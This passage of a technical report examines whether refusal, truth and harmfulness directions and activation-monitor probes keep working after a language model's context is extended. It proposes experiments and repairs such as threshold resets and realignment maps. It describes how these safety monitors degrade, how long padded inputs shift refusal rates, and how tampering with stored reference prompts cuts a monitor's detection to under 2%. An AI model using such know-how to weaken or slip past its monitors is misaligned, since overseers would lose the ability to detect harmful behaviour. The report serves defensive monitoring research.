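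Context extension might still make such reversals more common by allowing longer conversations. It could also change how strongly a model adapts to those conversations. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The study covers too few conversations to show how often reversals happen in ordinary use.

### Refusal rates also vary with input length

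In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI agents refused harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, Grok 4 Fast's fell substantially from about 80%, and GPT-5's stayed high. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals.

*LongSafety*, a 2025 benchmark with the same name as the 2024 training study, uses related documents instead of random tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 74.2% of the instructions safely on their own, but only 13.4% when they came with documents, which averaged 5,424 words. The 13.4% counts only instructions that the model answered safely both when they came before the document and when they came after it. This stricter criterion can't account for the whole drop, because a model that was safe 74.2% of the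 time in each position would be safe in both at least 48% of the time.

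## How to test a pair of models and repair what has moved

No published study seems to apply a concept direction from an original model to its extended version and report that result separately. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied persona vectors this way, but reported only an average that included another checkpoint. The closest work on truth is by Wu and Wei, who trained new truth probes on several checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, including the ones just before and after context extension, with a million labels for each. The probe error, 1 − AUROC, was 0.151 at the end of pretraining, 0.105 at the end of midtraining and 0.111 after the extension.

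The extension therefore lowered the AUROC only from 0.895 to 0.889. If the scores are normally distributed, the gap between the mean scores of true and false statements shrank by about 3% relative to their spread. But these figures come from new probes, and the midtraining probe's AUROC may have fallen much further. Running that probe on the released base model would settle this without further training of the language model.

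*Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) samples early, middle and late checkpoints within the extension stage. Its "mean-shift ratio", computed from the model's representations, rose during midtraining but had no steady trend during the extension. This ratio also doesn't measure whether an old direction still works.

### Four models from one checkpoint

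An experiment that isolates context extension needs four models that share a starting point:

- the original model
- a rescaled model, with the new rotary angles and no further training
- the extended model, with the new angles and long-context training
- a control model, with the old angles and equally long training on short text

| Comparison | Effect it measures |
|---|---|
| Original and rescaled | New angles alone |
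| Rescaled and extended | Long-context training, including any repair |
| Original and control | Ordinary further training |
| Control and extended | Context extension beyond ordinary training |

Dong and colleagues compared hidden states in the original, rescaled and extended models but had no control model. Some of the difference they measured after training could therefore be drift that any further training would cause.

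The control model should be trained on the same documents as the extended model, cut into pieces that fit the original window. The training recipe in *ArchSpace* makes this easy. Its long-context runs restore the weights and optimiser state from the pretrained checkpoint, then train on about 10 billion tokens in sequences of 64K. Tokens attend only within their own document, and rotary positions restart at each new document, so an 8K document inside a 64K sequence is processed exactly as it would be alone. A control run could use the same batches with a document boundary every 8K tokens and no YaRN.

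The control and extended models would still differ in two ways, the angles and the long documents. A fifth model, trained on the uncut documents with the original angles, would separate the effects of the two. This works only if the original angles can handle long text, as they can in the Qwen3.5 baseline in *ArchSpace*, which has a rotary base of 10 million. Training each model twice, with the data in a different order each time, would show how much directions vary from run to run.

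### Keeping the measurement the same

The researcher should give every model the same prompts in the same chat template and read the same layer and token position in each. In *Represented but misread* (2026), token position strongly affected how well probes for a text's authorship transferred between base and post-trained models. On the tokens of the text itself, the probes lost at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation at any layer, averaged across models. At the position where the model forms its answer, they transferred only partly, and in Gemma 3 4B hardly at all on newspaper text.

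Du and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. They took all three refusal directions from layer 11, but used the fourth token from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the supervised model and the last in the Instruct model. These different token positions may partly explain the low cosine they found.

The prompts need checking too. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) reports that some instructions in Alpaca, a common source of harmless prompts, refer to a passage that the dataset stores in a separate field. If a script loads only the instruction, the model gets a request to summarise a passage that isn't there, and it apologises. Varshney's refusal counter counted these apologies as refusals, which put the refusal rate on harmless prompts at 37.5%. After he fixed the script, the rate was 5%.

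Another useful check is to train a classifier on only the words of the prompts. Its AUROC doesn't depend on the language model, and it shows how well a probe could do by detecting vocabulary. On XSTest, where safe prompts contain alarming words, the best text-only classifier that Tsatsos tried reached 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for probes on the base models. If a probe barely beats the text-only score, its survival after context extension is weak evidence about the concept.

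### Public pairs that come close

The best public pair for testing refusal is Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the version that Gradient AI extended to 262K tokens. The original already refuses harmful requests, and Dong and colleagues have measured how far the extension moved its hidden states. A researcher can make the rescaled model by setting the rotary base in the original's configuration to 280 million, so only the control model would need training.

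*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) takes its refusal direction for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from layer 12 of 32, at the fifth token from the end of the prompt, which is the marker that closes the user's turn. A test can start by estimating the direction at that layer and token in both models, which keeps the comparison fair. Searching the other layers would then show whether the best layer has moved.

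For truth, harmfulness and personas, the checkpoint from the end of Olmo 3 7B's midtraining and the released base model make a cleaner pair, because only the extension separates them. The second half of midtraining can also serve as a rough substitute for the control model, because it used the old angles and about 50 billion tokens, as many as the extension. If a direction turned as much during that half as during the extension, the new angles are probably not the cause. The learning rate and some of the data differ between the two stages, so a small difference in how far the direction turned would be weak evidence about the effect of the angles.

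Liu and colleagues began extending Instella-MoE from a merged midtraining checkpoint, so this checkpoint is the right original. The right extended model is the checkpoint from the end of the long-document stage, before the extra training on mathematics and code. *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) compares extension methods under matched conditions and could provide more pairs.

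### The split-half yardstick

A cosine between v and v′ means little without a ceiling to compare it with. To find the ceiling, one can split the prompts at random into halves A and B and estimate the direction on each half in the same model. The cosine between these two estimates, the split-half cosine, shows how much sampling noise alone reduces agreement. The next step is to compare the original model's direction from half A with the extended model's direction from half B. This cosine contains the same kind of noise plus any real turn. If r and r′ are the split-half cosines in the two models, then

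cosine of the true directions ≈ measured cosine / √(r r′)

If the measured cosine is 0.90 and both split-half cosines are 0.92, the true directions have a cosine of about 0.98 and are 12 degrees apart. If both split-half cosines are 0.99, the true cosine is about 0.91 and the directions are 25 degrees apart. Split-half cosines vary from one random split to the next. If their standard deviation is 0.015, the gap between 0.90 and 0.92 could be noise, but the gap between 0.90 and 0.99 is large enough to indicate a real change.

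The number of prompts largely decides which case applies. Varshney gives a formula for the difference in means, assuming that hidden states vary equally in all directions:

split-half cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ),  where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts per class before the split, d is the number of dimensions, and ρ is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of a single coordinate within a class. A split-half cosine of 0.92 requires κ = 46, and 0.99 requires κ = 396. With d = 4,096 and ρ = 30, these values of κ require about 210 and 1,800 prompts per class, respectively.

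In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Varshney measured ρ values between 33 and 61 for harmful and harmless prompts. With 256 prompts per class, the split-half cosine was 0.978 to 0.994, and the formula was accurate to within 0.001.

When researchers use all their prompts in both models, the two estimates of a direction share much of their noise, so an unchanged direction can score above the split-half cosine. Heidari and colleagues measured cosines of at least 0.998 between post-trained Olmo 3 models with only 16 pairs of prompts, and two separate sets of eight pairs would be very unlikely to agree so closely. A cosine well below the split-half value is still good evidence that the direction has turned, but a cosine above it doesn't rule out a turn.

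Varshney applied the split-half comparison to quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. The 4-bit model's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the full-precision model's. Within the 4-bit model, the split-half cosine was 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across splits. Varshney counts a direction as turned only if its cosine is more than two standard deviations below the split-half value. That threshold was 0.970 here, so the 4-bit direction had turned. At 8 bits the cosine was 0.9999, and he detected no movement. He measured the split-half cosine inside each quantised model because quantisation can also make the estimates noisier, and the same advice applies to context-extended models.

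A few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values and can dominate a cosine. In one pair of models, Tsatsos found that the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he left out. He therefore divides both models' hidden states by the original model's standard deviation for each coordinate.

He also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". In models fine-tuned on a reasoning model's answers, these rotated about as much as the harmfulness direction did. The same comparison after context extension would show whether the truth or refusal direction had moved more than the controls.

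### What each outcome looks like

The test should also include steering with v and v′, scaled to the same norm, and should repeat the comparison at several norms. When Varshney added a refusal direction with the same norm as the hidden state, the model refused nearly all harmless prompts. At four times that norm it refused none, possibly because its output had become incoherent. A researcher who tried only one norm could mistake the effect of steering too strongly for a lost direction.

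The following table gives the pattern to expect for each outcome. "Ceiling" means the agreement that sampling noise allows.

| Outcome | Cosine of v and v′ | Carried-over AUROC | Refitted AUROC | False-positive rate at frozen threshold | Steering at matched norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | At the ceiling | As before | As before | On target | v works as well as v′ |
| Scores shifted or stretched | At the ceiling | As before | As before | Off target | v works as well as v′ |
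| Direction turned in a regular way | Below the ceiling | Below refitted until realigned | As before | Unreliable | v is weaker; its mapped version works |
| Direction needs fresh estimation | Below the ceiling | Below refitted even when realigned | As before | Unreliable | Only v′ works well |
| No single direction at this layer | Low, and v′ varies between halves | Low | Low | Unreliable | Neither works well |
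| Model depends less on the direction | At the ceiling | As before | As before | On target | Both are weaker than in the original |

In practice, results can be mixed. Tsatsos's probes, for example, kept nearly all their AUROC although the direction had turned. A developer could keep such a probe for monitoring the model, but should test v separately before using it to steer.

### Resetting the threshold

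The easiest repair keeps the probe and changes only its threshold. The developer runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and picks the threshold that flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 stored prompts on the first nine of their headline results, including the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B. The false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine.

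This repair depends on the probe still ranking prompts well. It can correct scores that have shifted or stretched, but it can't restore lost separation. In simulated data, Varshney found that a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% when the concept's signal had weakened instead. Plotting the new scores against the old ones for the same prompts helps distinguish a shift from a weaker signal. A pure shift gives a line with a slope of 1, whereas a weaker signal gives a flatter slope and more scatter.

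A correct false-positive rate doesn't guarantee that the monitor detects as much as before. After Mistral-7B's instruction tuning, the reset probe detected 35% of harmful prompts in one dataset, compared with 40% on the base model. Checking this requires labelled harmful prompts, though old ones are sufficient.

The stored prompts must also resemble the harmless prompts that the monitor will see. For an extended model, they should include long prompts, because position alone can shift the scores. The stored prompts must also be protected from tampering. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts among the 1,000 stored ones, the new threshold rose so far that the monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

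Developers without stored prompts might use live traffic to reset the threshold. If 2% of traffic scored above the old threshold before fine-tuning, they could choose a new one that 2% of traffic exceeds afterwards. Shire and Kim found that this works while the share of harmful prompts stays constant. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the monitor missed at least two thirds of harmful prompts.

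### Re-centring the hidden states

Re-centring subtracts the average change in hidden state from each new hidden state before the probe is applied. For a linear probe, this shifts every score by the same amount, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. Shire and Kim tested a fuller version, restandardisation, which replaces both the mean and the standard deviation of each coordinate with values from the new model. Correcting the mean alone accounted for about 76% of the improvement.

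The results of restandardisation depend heavily on the choice of reference prompts. When the reference was the probe's original training prompts, half of them harmful, restandardisation brought the false-positive rate to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. When the reference was traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the rate was 5 to 24 times its target, which was worse than no repair in eight of nine cases.

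Restandardisation fails when the reference set contains only harmless prompts, because their average score differs from that of the training set. Suppose harmful prompts score 3 standard deviations above harmless ones. The average of a balanced training set is then 1.5 standard deviations above the harmless average. Restandardising on harmless prompts alone moves their average to where the balanced average was, so every score rises by 1.5. A threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts now flags 20%. Restandardisation therefore requires a reference set with the same class balance as the training data, and a developer who has one could retrain the probe instead.

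### Realigning one model's space to the other's

If the direction itself has turned, a new threshold isn't enough, and the probe needs a realignment map. If h_i and h_i′ are the original and extended models' hidden states for the same token, ridge regression finds the matrix A and offset a that minimise

Σ ‖h_i − (A h_i′ + a)‖² + λ‖A‖²

where λ penalises large entries. The old probe then reads A h′ + a, which is equivalent to giving it the weights Aᵀw and a new offset. The Procrustes method allows A to be only a rotation or reflection. A steering vector has to go the other way, from the original model to the extended one, so it needs a map fitted in that direction.

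Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, explain why such maps might exist. Suppose two models use the same features, each model represents them in its hidden states through its own linear map, and every text activates each feature equally in both. A linear map plus a constant then turns the first model's hidden states into the second's, provided the first model hasn't discarded any feature that the second keeps. Bello and colleagues used a learned map to transfer steering vectors from Gemma-2B to Gemma-9B, including one that makes the model write about dogs. An original model and its context-extended version should be an easier case, since they are the same size and the extended model starts from the original's weights.

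Equal activation is the assumption that context extension is most likely to break. If a token now attends to words that it barely attended to before, its new hidden state can contain information about them that its old one lacks, and then no linear map can match the two states exactly.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence on realignment. Duan trained probes for harmfulness, personal information, high-stakes requests and refusal on two chat models, then quantised or fine-tuned the models and applied the probes unchanged. A probe had a "big drop" if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05 and an "operational failure" if it ended below 0.70. Duan did not count probes that started below 0.75.

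Quantisation caused big drops in about 2% of cases, and LoRA fine-tuning in 43%. Across all updates, the rate of big drops was 57% for personal information, 36% for harmfulness and 8% for refusal. Duan then tried realignment on a grid of 216 combinations of probe, layer and update. It repaired all 111 that needed repair, meaning that each regained at least half the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70.

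That rule is lenient, but the results were better than it required. Harmfulness probes recovered to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update, and personal-information probes regained nearly all of their earlier performance. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of hidden states made the probes worse, so the benefit came from real correspondence between the models.

Shire and Kim reached a less encouraging result because they measured something else. They kept the old threshold and counted a repair as successful only if the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of its target:

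| | Duan | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Problem before repair | AUROC had fallen | AUROC was nearly unchanged, but the threshold was often off |
| Measure of success | AUROC | False-positive rate at the old threshold |
| Ridge or unspecified map | 111 of 111 repaired | 0 of 27 on target |
| Procrustes map | Not reported separately | 14 of 27 on target |

The 27 cases are the 18 headline results and nine fine-tuning runs, and realignment preserved the AUROC in all of them. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a map can restore the ranking of prompts and still change the scale of their scores. If ridge regression shrinks the spread of harmless scores by 20%, a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts will flag only 0.18%, although the AUROC stays the same. Shire and Kim's tests of this shrinkage explanation gave mixed results. They also fitted their maps on only 1,000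 stored prompts, too few to determine a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, although every token of a neutral text could have supplied another training pair.

A developer who realigns a probe should reset its threshold afterwards, and would be wise to compare it with a newly trained probe. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study of Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which realigning probes after post-training closed much of the gap, but the realigned probes sometimes did worse than the untouched ones.

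Another option is to design the probe for reuse from the start. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes anchored probes, which use comparisons between a hidden state and the hidden states of a fixed set of anchor texts. These comparisons don't change if the whole space is rotated. Shire and Kim report that in Bakker and Louizos's tests, ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC after LoRA fine-tuning, and one version of the anchored probes lost less. Nobody seems to have tried either method on a context-extended model.

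### Estimating the direction again

The most reliable repair is to compute v′ from labelled examples on the extended model. In 42 cases that Duan checked, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the concept was usually still there. This repair takes little compute. Varshney's measurements at six layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 512 prompts, took about three minutes on a free GPU. Labelling the examples is most of the work, but developers often have labels already. Context extension doesn't change whether a prompt is harmful or a statement is false, so developers can run stored examples through the new model and keep the old labels.

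Some cases need new labels. A refusal direction that separates refused prompts from answered ones depends on which prompts the extended model refuses, so someone has to label its new answers. Persona vectors need new continuations and new scores for the same reason. Developers who kept the probe but not its training examples have to collect labels again if realignment fails. Developers who want to monitor long documents but have labels only for short prompts also need new ones, because they can't use the old labels to measure how often the monitor misses a harmful passage deep in a long input.
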